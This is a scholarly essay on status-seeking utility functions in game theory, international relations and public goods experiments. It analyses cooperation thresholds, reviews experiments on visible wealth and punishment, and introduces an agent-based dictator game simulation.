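People may want to be ahead of others only because of what it gets them. Harold Cole, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed this in 1992 with a model of saving and marriage, which started a family of matching models that Truyts surveys. Suppose three men have $10,000, $12,000 and $15,000, three women have $5,000, $10,000 and $20,000, and everybody wants a rich partner because couples share their money. The richest man marries the richest woman, and so on down. If the man with $12,000 saves another $4,000, he overtakes the man above him and marries the woman with $20,000 instead of the one with $10,000. He cares only about what he can consume, but he saves as if he cared about his rank. Whom he marries depends on his rank and not on how far ahead he is, so the model supports Frank's rank utility better than the BTH's sum of differences.

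Ramalingam describes another advantage of caring about relative output, in a model where two workers choose how much to care before an employer offers them contracts. Caring makes the job less pleasant, so the employer has to offer better terms. The weaker worker becomes competitive and ends up with higher pay, while the stronger one comes to want the other to do well and works less hard. Both workers gain money from caring, which has no value to them in itself, and the employer's profits fall.

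Postlewaite argued in 1998 that a utility function with status in it can be shorthand for a model in which people value status only for what it brings them. Suppose each dollar by which a person is ahead of their neighbours brings them invitations, credit and help worth λ dollars. That person will make the same choices as somebody who enjoys each dollar of the lead itself as much as λ dollars of their own. Fitting the BTH utility to either person's choices gives the same λ, however much data there is from that one setting.

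Testing whether people want status as a means or enjoy it for itself requires changing the benefits that status brings. If nobody who hands out invitations or credit can see who is ahead, λ should fall to zero for someone who wants status as a means and stay the same for someone who enjoys it. The American choices about being rich and looking rich come close to this test, and people placed little value on a lead that others couldn't see. But looking rich can be a pleasure in itself as well as a source of favours, and Bottan and colleagues didn't try to separate the two. The finding that status matters beyond the need to belong doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't address material benefits.

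Anonymous ultimatum games seem instead to show a direct taste for status, since a responder who turns down $2 from a stranger gets no social benefit from refusing. But Truyts suggests that such a taste may be an emotional shortcut that developed because high status usually brings benefits, and people could still follow it in a laboratory where status brings none. The distinction matters for simulating societies because if λ stands for the benefits of rank, it should change when those benefits do. The agents in the BTH models keep λ = 1 however their society develops.

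## What the relative term does to cooperation between fixed partners

Comparisons affect behaviour most when one person's choice changes what another person has, as every choice does in a social dilemma. Take a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, played by two people who compare themselves only with each other. If both cooperate or both defect, they get the same amount, so these outcomes are still worth 3 and 1 to a BTH agent. At λ = 1, a player who exploits a cooperator gets $5 and a lead of $5, for a utility of 10, while the exploited player gets nothing and falls $5 behind, for a utility of −5.

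| Value to the first player at λ = 1 | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3 | −5 |
| **First player defects** | 10 | 1 |

For any λ, T becomes T + λ(T − S) and S becomes S − λ(T − S), while R and P stay the same. The relative term therefore adds λ(T − S) to what a player loses by cooperating, whatever the other player does. A player who cooperates gives up a $5 lead over a cooperator or falls $5 behind a defector. A purely selfish player loses 2 by cooperating with a cooperator and 1 by cooperating with a defector, while a BTH agent with λ = 1 loses 7 and 6. Neither cooperates if they play only once, so the extra loss matters only when something else would have made cooperation worthwhile.

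The political scientist Michael Taylor analysed this game decades before the BTH papers. *The Possibility of Cooperation* (Taylor, 1987), a revision of a 1976 book, gives each player a weighted average of their own payoff and their lead, and calls the result a Game of Difference. A BTH agent with one neighbour and λ = 1 weights the two equally. Taylor showed that a prisoner's dilemma remains one under this change but becomes "more severe", because the temptation to defect grows. The exception is when both players care only about their lead, which makes them indifferent between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Taylor took the idea from Thomas Hobbes, who thought people want eminence over others, and he read Hobbes's account of life without government as a Game of Difference with many players.

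### Playing again and again

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. Suppose that both cooperate until one defects, after which the other never cooperates again. Let δ be the value today of a dollar due in the next round, or equivalently the chance that there will be a next round. A player who defects gains once, and from then on gets P instead of R in each round. Cooperation lasts if δ is at least

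(T − R + λ(T − S)) / (T − P + λ(T − S))

With the payoffs above, the required δ is 0.5 for a purely selfish player and 7/9, or about 0.78, for a BTH agent. If δ is the chance of another round, selfish players can cooperate when they expect to play at least two rounds, while BTH agents need to expect at least four and a half. As λ grows, the required δ approaches 1.

The relative term raises the requirement because it increases the reward for defecting without changing the penalty. A BTH agent gains 7 from the first defection, while a selfish agent gains 2. After that, both players defect and earn the same amount, so the first defector loses only money, 2 per round, whether it is a BTH agent or a selfish one.

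Sustaining cooperation requires more patience when retaliation is milder. Under tit for tat, a player cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. Taylor considered a player who defects once against this strategy and then copies the other player in turn. The two then take turns exploiting each other, and each averages $2.50 a round instead of $3. Their leads and deficits cancel over time, but the first defector gets the lead first, which an impatient player values. To deter this, δ must be at least 2/3 for selfish players and 7/8 for BTH agents, which means selfish players must expect at least three rounds and BTH agents at least eight.

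### Stag hunts and games of Chicken

In a stag hunt, cooperation is the best reply to cooperation, so a small relative term does not remove the cooperative outcome. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if they hunt the stag together, a hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Deserting a partner who hunts the stag is worth 3 + 3λ, which exceeds 4 when λ is above 1/3, and the game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma. In general, the threshold for λ is (R − T)/(T − S).

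Below the threshold, the relative term still makes cooperation riskier. A purely selfish hunter goes for the stag if the chance that the other does the same is above 75%. With a relative term, the chance has to be above (3 + 3λ)/4, which is 90% at λ = 0.2 and 100% at λ = 1/3. Two hunters who largely trust each other may therefore both hunt hares, even though each would still rather share the stag than desert the other.

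In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. The worst outcome is a crash, so the best reply to a driver who won't swerve is to swerve. With T = 5, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, a driver who swerves alone gets 1 but finishes 4 behind. Once λ is above 1/4, that driver would rather crash, so both drive on and get nothing, when they could have had 3 each by swerving. Taylor noted that a strong enough wish for superiority turns Chicken into a prisoner's dilemma.

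### Games with one neighbour among several

Most people have more than one neighbour, and this weakens the relative term when they play in pairs. An agent that earns a dollar from one neighbour also gains a dollar relative to each of its other neighbours. The effective weight w = λ/(1 + λk) on its partner's money therefore falls as the number of neighbours k rises.

With four neighbours and λ = 1, exploiting a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma above is worth 25. The agent gets $5, leads the partner by $5 and increases its lead over each of the three bystanders by $5. Calculated the same way, mutual cooperation is worth 12, mutual defection 4, and being exploited −5. The patience required to sustain cooperation is therefore (25 − 12)/(25 − 4), or 0.62. An agent with k neighbours and λ = 1 plays like an agent with one neighbour and λ = 1/k, so with ten neighbours the requirement falls to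 0.56, close to the selfish player's 0.5.

The stag hunt also recovers as neighbours are added. At λ = 1 it is a prisoner's dilemma for an agent with one or two neighbours and a stag hunt for an agent with four or more. To hunt stag, the agent must still be more confident than a selfish hunter that its partner will do the same, about 94% with four neighbours and 83% with ten. If the relative term averages over neighbours instead of summing, its effect fades faster, because an agent with ten neighbours and λ = 1 then plays like an agent with one neighbour and λ = 1/19.

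This depends on bystanders getting nothing from the partners' cooperation. Partners who cooperate do better relative to the bystanders, and a BTH agent gains as much utility from that as it loses from raising its partner's payoff.

### A pot that everybody shares

A public good has no bystanders. Let a be the private return, meaning the amount that each member of the group, including the contributor, gets back for each dollar in the pot. An agent linked to all k other members loses 1 − a by contributing a dollar, while each of the others gains a. Its utility changes by

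(1 + λk)(a − 1) − λka = a − (1 + λk)

so it contributes only if a is at least 1 + λk. The private return counts only once, because everybody receives it. What remains is the dollar that the contributor alone has given up, which counts once in the absolute term and λ times against each neighbour.

In the usual experiment a is below 1, so selfish players don't contribute either. Suppose instead that each dollar returned $3 to every member of a group of four. A selfish player would put in everything. A BTH agent with λ = 1 would keep its money, because it would need a return of at least $4. An agent that averaged its comparisons instead of adding them would need only 1 + λ, or $2, however large the group. Taylor used the average when he extended the Game of Difference to many players, so his condition doesn't depend on the number of rivals.

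When play is repeated, adding neighbours affects the two kinds of game differently. Suppose a = 0.5 and everyone stops contributing for good as soon as anyone withholds. A BTH agent that withholds a dollar gains 1 − a + λk once and loses (k + 1)a − 1 in every later round, so the patience required is (1 − a + λk)/(k(a + λ)). The table compares this with the prisoner's dilemma above, at λ = 1.

| Neighbours | Pairwise game: BTH agent | Pairwise game: selfish player | Shared pot: BTH agent | Shared pot: selfish player |
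|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

In a bigger group, each dollar in the pot pays out to more people, so selfish players need very little patience to keep contributing. BTH agents need only slightly less patience than in a smaller group, so the gap in patience between the two types widens from 0.33 to 0.60. In the pairwise game, this gap shrinks from 0.19 to 0.06.

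Inequality aversion has the opposite effect. Fehr and Schmidt proved that a player contributes nothing if a + β is below 1, where β is the guilt parameter, but may contribute if the sum is above 1 and enough others do the same. A player who withholds a dollar while everyone else contributes finishes a dollar ahead of each of them, and this lead lowers the player's utility by β, which can be a reason to contribute. Setting β = −λk gives the BTH condition, in which the lead raises utility and so adds to the reward for withholding.

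Cooperation among inequality-averse players is fragile, though. With a = 0.5 and four players, one member with a + β below 1 is enough to stop everyone from contributing, because the others mind being behind. Of the four types of people that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, only the 40% with β = 0.6 have a + β of at least 1, so about one in forty random groups of four consists entirely of potential contributors. Even such a group contributes only if each member expects the others to. Expectations don't affect BTH agents' choices, since withholding is best for them whatever the others do.

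### Paying to punish

Envy makes contributions harder to sustain without punishment, but easier to sustain when a second stage lets players pay to reduce each other's earnings. Fehr and Schmidt proved that a group with such a stage can sustain full contributions if it contains some "conditionally cooperative enforcers", who are willing to contribute when others do and mind being behind enough to punish anyone who doesn't. One enforcer can be enough. If the other three members of a group of four are purely selfish, an enforcer with α = 4 will punish as long as destroying a dollar costs less than about 27 cents, and an enforcer with α = 1 as long as it costs less than about 17 cents. The punishment removes exactly the free rider's advantage, so the selfish members gain nothing by withholding.

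A BTH agent will also punish, for the same reason it would burn a neighbour's money, whenever destroying a dollar costs it less than w (25 cents with three neighbours and λ = 1). But it punishes a generous neighbour as readily as a free rider, whereas in Fehr and Gächter's experiments most punishment was by contributors against free riders.

Such punishment can't deter anyone. If it is cheap enough, everybody gets punished whatever they do, and if it is too expensive, nobody does. In a single game, contributions are zero either way. Cheap punishment also creates a new dilemma. If each dollar spent on punishment destroys $5, a BTH agent with three neighbours gains 5 − 4 = 1 in utility for every dollar it spends. But if all four members spend a dollar and each loses $5 to the others' punishment, everyone is $6 poorer and their relative standing is unchanged.

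BTH agents who expect to meet again can still agree to punish only free riders, and each may keep to this rule for fear of losing the others' cooperation in future rounds, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The pleasure of hurting a neighbour makes the rule harder to keep.

### Relative gains between states

Taylor suspected that the wish for superiority mattered most in relations between states, and scholars of international relations debated this at length from 1988. Neoliberal institutionalists such as Robert Keohane thought that states could cooperate without a world government because they deal with each other repeatedly and can set up institutions that make promises more credible. Realists, who see international politics as a struggle for security among states with no authority above them, were more pessimistic about cooperation.

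The realist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that the institutionalists had overlooked what he saw as a state's main goal, "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities", because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. In his "amended" prisoner's dilemma, a state's utility is V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's payoff, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them, not a number of neighbours. Replacing k with λ gives the BTH utility for an agent with one neighbour, which Grieco published nearly thirty years before Snellman and his co-authors' first paper. Grieco attributes the relative term to fear of what a rival might do with a lead, whereas BTH agents want a lead for its own sake.

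Grieco also stated his argument in words, as a rule that a state will refuse to cooperate if its partner gains more. His formula is more lenient, as Lieshout (1992) pointed out in *Neo-institutional realism*. If a state expects 25 from a deal, its partner expects 60, and the coefficient is 0.7, the state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it should accept. This is equivalent to an ultimatum game in which the state is offered 29.4% of the total, and a BTH responder with λ = 0.7 accepts anything above 29.2%. Lieshout added that the rule leaves out what happens if the state refuses. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance that benefits its ally far more than itself.

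The dispute then turned to the number of states. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern for relative gains makes cooperation harder between two states, and that it is a good reason to treat their relations as a prisoner's dilemma. But he found that it matters much less if the game is not already a dilemma, and less again with more than two competitors. The shrinking effective weight explains the second result, because a state that refuses a profitable deal to keep one rival from gaining falls behind all its other rivals. Snidal concluded that relative gains could not justify the realists' general pessimism, although they might influence who cooperates with whom when a few large states dominate.

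His first conclusion needs a qualification, because how easily a game turns into a dilemma depends on the payoffs. The stag hunt above becomes a dilemma at λ = 1/3, but if the stag is worth 10 to each hunter and the hare 4, the threshold is 1.5.

Another objection concerns the kind of cooperation. CORDIS's *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, the summary of a European Union research project, notes that Snidal's model covers only two cooperating states with others outside. It argues that his conclusion fails for public goods with many participants who care about both absolute and relative gains. The BTH utility allows both sides to be right. If m of an agent's k neighbours benefit from a good as much as the agent does, contributing pays when

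a ≥ (1 + λk) / (1 + λ(k − m))

With ten neighbours and λ = 1, the required return is 1.1 when one neighbour shares the good, about 1.4 when three do, and 11 when all ten do. Snidal's argument therefore holds while most rivals stay outside the arrangement, but fails as the arrangement grows to include everyone.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, objected that both camps explained different behaviour by assuming different preferences. In his model, changes in the constraints that states face account for whether they cooperate and how much they seem to care about relative gains. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, a 2024 blog post, explains the comparison with economics behind this. Economists assume that a firm maximises profit whether it has a monopoly or many competitors, and they derive its behaviour from its market.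 A theorist who instead assumes that states care about relative gains can't then use evidence about their behaviour to show why they care.

Powell took the point further in 1994. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* recounts his argument that the debate had mistaken an effect for a cause, since concern for relative gains depends on how secure states are. A state might want a lead only for the territory it could seize, just as a person might want status only for what it buys. Such a state would stop caring about gaps if new defences made conquest impossible. The post adds that when states divide something fixed, such as a disputed border region, one side's gain is the other's loss. In that case λ doesn't change which division a state prefers, because its utility is 1 + 2λ times its own gain, which ranks the divisions the same way as its own gain alone.

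Grieco answered both critics in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). He objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other reasons for states to worry about gaps. Snidal responded with a further proof that the effect fades as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco disliked. This proof addresses the technical complaint but not the public goods objection, which concerns the type of game.

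Lieshout adopted Taylor's weighted average but let the weight on gaps rise as two states become closer and more equal in power, so a great power hardly minds a small partner's gains. *相対的利得と国際交渉のダイナミクス* (海老名 2022), by Ichiro Ebina, studies governments that choose negotiators to bargain for them. It finds that repeated talks can reach an efficient agreement no matter how much the governments care about relative gains, but that strong concern slows progress and weakens the incentive to keep renegotiating.

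### The terms on which people cooperate

*Concern with Relative Position and Productive Social Cooperation* (Tyssedal, 2024), a draft philosophy paper, starts from a stag hunt in which sharing the stag gives each hunter 10 and a hare gives 4. The players put position first and compare amounts only when their position is the same. Each would therefore rather have a hare while the other has nothing than share a stag, which turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. This result depends on the strict priority. A BTH agent with λ = 1 and one neighbour values sharing the stag at 10 and taking a hare while its partner hunts the stag at 8, so it still faces a stag hunt. However, it needs to be 80% sure that its partner will hunt the stag, compared with 40% for a selfish hunter.

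Tyssedal doubts that the added temptation is a serious obstacle over time, because people who keep cooperating pull ahead of those who don't. He also describes a model by Ennio Bilancini and Leonardo Boncinelli (2022) in which a stag hunt feeds into a tournament. Hunting stag prevails when only a few top players get prizes, because nobody can reach the top by hunting only hares. Hunting hare prevails when many players get prizes.

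He then supposes that the partners can divide the stag unequally and that either can refuse to hunt. Because either can refuse, a hunter who cares about position has bargaining power. If both would otherwise get 4, the weaker hunter refuses anything less than half of the 20, however much the better hunter contributes. A BTH agent would accept 8 and leave its partner 12, because it demands only a third of the 12 that cooperation adds, on top of the 4 it would get anyway. If one hunter would get more than the other alone, Tyssedal's players can agree on unequal shares that preserve the existing order. A BTH agent would still ask for a third of the gain, since existing gaps don't affect its calculation.

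Two hunters who cooperate and leave a third with a hare gain both food and relative status. In Tyssedal's example, a skilled hunter who can choose between two helpers offers one of them 5 and keeps 15, and the helper accepts because 5 is still more than the 4 left for the other. A BTH helper would refuse, because it would gain only 1 while the skilled hunter gained much more. But the presence of a bystander does weaken a BTH helper's bargaining position. At λ = 1, it will accept as little as a quarter of the joint gain, instead of a third. It also prefers to keep the third person out, because its utility rises by 12 if two of them gain 6 each and by only 6 if all three do.

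Those left out may be able to sabotage the hunt, and here the BTH utility gives the same ranking as Tyssedal's. Suppose productive people get 10 and the rest get 4 if the productive keep what they make, everyone gets 7 if they share, and everyone gets 3 if the rest fight. Selfish people would never fight, because they would lose 1, but anyone with λ above 1/6 would, because fighting also removes a gap of 6. Tyssedal concludes that the two sides cycle between sharing, breaking the agreement and fighting, with no equilibrium, and that feelings of fairness may have evolved because they made the agreement last. On his own payoffs, however, conflict is an equilibrium. Once the rest are fighting, the productive gain nothing by offering to share unless the others stop, and the others gain nothing by stopping unless the productive share.

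## Experiments in which people can see what others earn or own

Experimenters can't use the usual public goods game to distinguish people who want to have more than others from people who only want money, because neither has a reason to contribute. They have therefore changed what participants know about each other's money, or paid them according to their rank, and kept the rest of the game the same.

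### Paying people by rank

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, had 120 economics students play ten rounds in groups of five, which a computer reshuffled after every round. Each student got 60 tokens a round. A token was worth one cent if the student kept it, and half a cent to every member of the group if it went into the pot. Forty students were paid what they earned. Another 40 were paid the same way but also learned their rank in the group after each round. The last 40 were paid only for their rank, from 95 cents for the highest earner down to 65 cents for the lowest. These payments always added up to $4 per group each round, so cooperating couldn't raise a group's total pay.

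| Condition | Contributed in round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | All rounds | Decisions to contribute nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid by earnings | 56.0% | 48.1% | 26.5% | 44.1% | 27.8% |
| Paid by earnings, rank shown | 45.8% | 23.1% | 9.0% | 22.8% | 43.3% |
| Paid by rank | 32.7% | 9.2% | 5.4% | 12.6% | 74.5% |

The students in the bottom row are the closest any experiment has come to a group of pure status seekers, and they behaved as the theory predicts, but the experimenter had to pay them by rank to get that behaviour. A BTH agent with λ = 1 and four rivals loses 4.5 cents' worth of utility for every token it contributes under the ordinary rules, so it would contribute nothing in any of the three conditions. The students paid by earnings contributed three and a half times as much as those paid by rank, so most of them were not already trying to rank above the others.

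Andreoni asked whether people contribute out of kindness or out of confusion about the rules. He counted students who contributed even when paid by rank as confused, because contributing could only hurt them. When students saw their rank but were paid by earnings, more of them contributed, and he counted these extra contributors as kind. By this count, at least 43% of cooperation came from kindness and at least 33% from confusion, while the cause of the rest was unclear.

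In Andreoni's public goods experiment, showing students their rank, with no money attached to it, cut contributions by about half. In the last four rounds these students contributed 9.5% of their tokens, compared with 7.3% for those paid by rank and 30.2% for those who saw no ranks. This result matters most for the better-than hypothesis (BTH), but Andreoni offered two explanations for it and did not choose between them. News of a low rank may teach confused players that they earn more by free riding, or it may turn people's attention from helping one another to finishing first. If the second explanation is right, many people have a competitive motive that affects their choices only when they can see how they rank.

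*Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, a follow-up to Andreoni's study, also attributed about half of all cooperation to confusion, and found that the disappearance of confusion could explain the whole decline in contributions over time. Andreoni, by contrast, thought most of the confusion was gone by round five, and attributed the later decline to kind people giving up on the others.

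Competition for rank doesn't have to reduce contributions. Angelovski, Neugebauer and Servátka ranked group members by how much they contributed and gave high contributors a larger share of the public good. The median contribution was the full endowment throughout the game. When ranks were random, contributions were lower and declined over time. A BTH agent would also compete for rank here if the larger share brought it enough money.

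### Seeing neighbours' wealth

In the experiment closest to the BTH models, people chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours in a network, and some could see how rich those neighbours were. Nishi, Shirado and colleagues ran 80 sessions with 1,462 people in total (*Inequality and visibility of wealth in experimental social networks*). Each group had about 17 members, who began with about five neighbours each. In each of ten rounds, a player either cooperated, paying 50 units per neighbour so that every neighbour received 100, or defected, which cost nothing and gave nothing. Players then learned what their neighbours had done, and some could make or break links. The units were converted into real money at the end.

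The researchers gave players an average of 500 units each to start and set the inequality between them at a Gini coefficient of 0, 0.2 or 0.4. The coefficient is 0 when everybody has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. The researchers separately varied whether players saw only their own accumulated wealth or also the wealth of each neighbour.

In an experiment by Nishi and colleagues, making wealth visible lowered the cooperation rate by about 21 percentage points. Players also had about one neighbour fewer, and their average wealth was about 490 units lower, a difference nearly as large as their average starting wealth. Initial inequality had no detectable effect on cooperation. Nishi and colleagues think players had fewer neighbours because there were fewer cooperators worth linking to.

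If people can compare only the wealth they can see, the BTH predicts that making wealth visible will reduce cooperation, as it did in the experiment. Cooperating costs a purely selfish player with five neighbours 250 units. A BTH agent with λ = 1 also counts one sixth of the neighbours' 500-unit gain as a loss, which raises the cost to about 333. When two neighbours both cooperate, each gains 50 units from their link, but the BTH agent values that gain at only about 42. Starting gaps in wealth cancel out of the agent's utility, so its choice shouldn't depend on initial inequality. In the experiment, the average player's choice didn't depend on it either.

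The individual choices fit less well. In the groups that started out very unequal, players who were richer than their neighbours cooperated less than poorer ones. In groups that started equal, richer players cooperated more. Neither pattern appeared when wealth was hidden. Being ahead would not change how much a BTH agent cooperates. Inequality aversion predicts that richer players will be more willing to give and poorer ones less, which matches the equal groups but is the reverse of what happened in the unequal ones. No known utility function of this kind produces both patterns. Wealth may mean different things in the two settings, because players in an equal group can become rich only by doing well with their neighbours, while most rich players in an unequal group started rich.

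Rich defectors who continued to defect next to poorer cooperators also sustained the inequality. When players couldn't see each other's wealth, the Gini coefficient settled near 0.16 regardless of its starting value. When they could see it and the coefficient started at 0.4, it ended about 0.10 higher than in groups that had the same starting value but couldn't see wealth.

The study doesn't establish that envy or ambition caused the drop in cooperation. Nishi and colleagues list several possible causes, including a feeling that the game is a competition, a belief that wealth signals social position, and a fear of coming near last. Hirokazu Shirado, one of the researchers, told the Yale Daily News, "We don't know why people defect more in the visibility situations". He suspected that people saw something unfair in the unequal groups, but cooperation fell in the equal ones too. Gächter (2015),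 in *Visible inequality breeds more inequality*, notes that the experiments ran online, so the neighbours were strangers who met for about half an hour.

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues replicated one part of this result in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, which repeated 21 studies and found a significant effect in the original direction for 13 of them. With 792 people, more than twice as many as in the original comparison, visible wealth again produced more inequality in groups that started out very unequal, though the effect was 58% of its original size. They tested only this rise in inequality, not the fall in cooperation that the BTH depends on.

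The finding about richer players deserves more caution. In a related study, Stéphane Côté and colleagues claimed in 2015 that high inequality makes people with higher incomes less generous. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *High economic inequality leads higher-income individuals to be less generous*, lists one attempt to repeat the result, which failed in 2024.

### When some people have more to contribute

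In the network games, players received their initial wealth only once, and sharing cost everyone the same. Oliver Hauser and colleagues (2019) studied repeated public goods games where players differ in how much they receive each round and in how productive their contributions are. Cooperation was most successful when the more productive players also received more, and it quickly broke down when the less productive players did.

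Suppose one player receives $75 a round and another $25, and the pot is split equally. If the richer player's contributions are multiplied by 1.9 and the poorer player's by 1.3, both end up with $87.50 when they contribute everything. If the multipliers are swapped, both get $72.50, and the richer player would do better if nobody contributed. Purely selfish players who expect to meet again could therefore contribute everything in the first case but not in the second, which matches the direction of the experimental result.

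Social preferences do worse here. To a BTH agent with λ = 1, keeping $75 while the other player has $25 is worth 125, so the richer player would turn down full cooperation in both cases. In the first case, it would agree to contribute at most about half of its money if the poorer player contributed everything. Inequality aversion instead predicts too much cooperation. With a guilt parameter of 0.6, an inequality-averse player values the $75 at only 45 and would contribute everything even in the case where cooperation actually collapsed.

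### Earnings or contributions

In the network experiment, seeing wealth gave people information they didn't otherwise have. Nikos Nikiforakis's *Contribution and Payoff Feedback in Public Good Experiments with Punishment* compared groups that saw what each member contributed to a public good with groups that saw what each member earned. Anyone who knows the rules and the group total can work out either figure from the other, so both kinds of group had the same information. The 48 students, at Royal Holloway, played ten rounds in fixed groups of four and could pay to punish each other after each round. Groups that saw contributions kept contributing about half their money. In groups that saw earnings, contributions fell steadily after the second round.

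With six groups in each condition, the difference was only marginally significant. Nikiforakis (2010), in *Feedback, punishment and cooperation in public good experiments*, reports the same result, with significantly less cooperation when people saw earnings than when they saw contributions. He attributes it to the standards that groups settle on, since a list of contributions suggests an amount that everyone ought to give and a list of earnings doesn't.

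The BTH formula predicts no difference between the two kinds of feedback, since the leads are identical and a simulated agent always knows them. The formula could still account for a difference if λ depends on attention and a list of earnings draws attention to the gaps. This is plausible, but λ would then depend on the display as much as on the person.

In *Feedback and dynamics in public good experiments*, Bigoni and Suetens also found that people contributed less with feedback on earnings than with feedback on contributions. An earlier version of the paper, *Ignorance is not always Bliss*, reports that contributions fell more slowly when people received both kinds of information on top of the group total. Seeing other people's earnings therefore seems to harm cooperation when it replaces information about who gave what, but it doesn't do so by itself.

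*Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* (Fiala and Suetens, 2017) provides the broadest evidence, a meta-analysis of 71 public goods studies with 5,565 participants. After controlling for the private return on contributions, groups that saw each member's earnings contributed about 12 percentage points less of their money, and groups that saw each member's contribution gave about 6 points more. Where the return was below 0.7, as it usually is, the reduction from showing earnings was 17 to 18 points. However, only about 13 of the treatments showed individual earnings, and without controlling for the return, the effect across all the studies was smaller and could have been due to chance. In experiments on competing firms, there was also less collusion when each firm saw the others' profits.

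Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West (2013) varied what people knew about the effect of contributing. People cooperated at similar levels whether or not they had been told that their contributions benefited others. When the researchers made this benefit more obvious, cooperation fell, although kindness should have raised it. A competitive preference would lower cooperation, but so would learning how the game works. Burton-Chellew and West mainly used the result to argue that people don't contribute because they care about others.

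### Copying whoever earns most

Imitation could explain why contributions fall when players see each other's earnings, even if they want only more money and don't care about status. Everyone gets the same amount from the pot, so the highest earner is always the person who contributed least. Suppose four players with $20 each contribute $20, $15, $10 and nothing, and each gets back 40 cents for every dollar in the pot. They finish with $18, $23, $28 and $38. If the other three copy the player with $38, nobody contributes in the next round and everyone finishes with $20. Fiala and Suetens describe this as an imitation spiral.

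A wish to be ahead should lower contributions from the first round, whereas imitation can start only once there is someone to copy. In Nikiforakis's first experiment, groups that were going to see earnings contributed slightly more than the others at the start and less only in later rounds, which imitation explains better. Andreoni's results fit status better. Students who knew they would learn their rank contributed 10 percentage points less in the first round, although with 40 people in each condition this could be due to chance. They also never saw what the top earner in their group had done. A player who came fourth could work out that the people ranked above had contributed less, but that takes more thought than copying.

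The network experiment is the hardest to explain by imitation. In every condition, players saw whether their neighbours cooperated, so making wealth visible added only information about who was rich. In the very unequal groups, poorer players were more likely to cooperate than their richer neighbours, so they weren't copying the rich. Bigoni and Suetens also found that people differ in whom they copy. Those most inclined to contribute tended to follow the highest contributor, and preferred to look at contributions when they could choose what to see.

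Some of the decline in contributions can be explained without status or imitation of the rich. *Selfish-biased conditional cooperation*, an experiment that varied feedback and asked people what they expected others to give, supports the idea that people match each other's contributions but give slightly less. If everybody gives 92% of what the group gave in the previous round, contributions fall from 56% to about 26% of people's money over ten rounds, almost exactly as they did among Andreoni's students who saw no ranks. A relative term in the utility function is therefore useful only if it explains the extra decline when people see earnings or ranks. Imitation accounts for much of that extra decline in small groups, and I know of no public goods experiment that rules it out there.

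### Punishing free riders and punishing contributors

Punishment is better evidence of motives, because a player who pays to make somebody poorer isn't copying a high earner. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) let people in groups of four pay to reduce one another's earnings. In groups whose members changed every round, people contributed an average of 58% of their money with punishment and 19% without it. In groups that stayed together, contributions with punishment rose close to 100%. Most of the punishment fell on free riders, as inequality aversion predicts and a competitive preference does not.

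Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) ran the same game with students in 16 cities and found that in some places people also often punished those who had contributed at least as much as they had. They called this antisocial punishment. Students in Boston, where it was rare, contributed 18 of their 20 tokens on average, while those in Athens, where it was common, contributed fewer than 6. It was more frequent in societies with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

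Inequality aversion can't explain antisocial punishment of somebody who contributed more, because that person is already behind. Spite can, and Fehr and Gächter had listed it as a possible reason, along with errors and two kinds of revenge. The BTH formula describes a form of spite, but it predicts no punishment at the prices in these experiments. Herrmann and colleagues' players paid one token to take three from somebody else. This would be worthwhile only if the effective weight reached one third, and with three neighbours it always stays below that.

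The formula can still work if people compare themselves only with the person they are punishing. But such people would punish free riders and contributors alike, so cities that punished free riders more should also have punished contributors more. Herrmann and colleagues found instead that cities differed far more in how much they punished contributors than in how much they punished free riders.

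In Nikiforakis's first experiment, people who had contributed less than their target carried out 32.8% of punishments when groups saw contributions and 12.7% when groups saw earnings. If low contributors punish to extend their lead in earnings, seeing that lead should encourage them to punish. Seeing earnings seems instead to direct punishment at the highest earners, as envy would. Nikiforakis suggested another, strategic motive for low contributors. The lowest contributor in a group can anonymously punish the second lowest, who will blame the cooperators and contribute more next time.

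Revenge is also common when the rules allow it. Engelmann and Nikiforakis compared 30-round games with and without the chance to retaliate against punishment. Punishment raised earnings when people couldn't retaliate, but they found no evidence of earnings gains over time when people could. Kamei (2025) had teams of three decide together whether to punish, and read the messages team members sent each other. The teams punished mainly out of anger at low contributions, and retaliated mainly out of anger at having been punished.

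## Sharing when agents choose their partners: the network dictator game

In a single dictator game, a BTH agent with one neighbour gets a utility of 2 − 3x from giving away a share x of $1, the same as from an accepted offer in the ultimatum game. Since the receiver can't refuse, the agent's best choice is to give nothing.

Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, combined the results of more than a hundred experiments. On average, dictators gave 28% of the money. About 36% of them gave nothing, and about 12% gave more than half. In their 2018 simulation, Snellman and colleagues try to produce similar figures from status seeking by letting receivers leave, which they can't do in the laboratory.

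### One cycle of play

The program starts with 100 agents, a random network of links between them and a random giving rate x for each agent, and runs for 10,000 cycles. In each cycle, every linked pair plays the dictator game twice, with each agent as dictator once. The dictator always divides a sum of 1, and each agent gives the same share x to every neighbour. At the end of the cycle, the program subtracts the living cost c from each agent's wealth, which cannot fall below zero.

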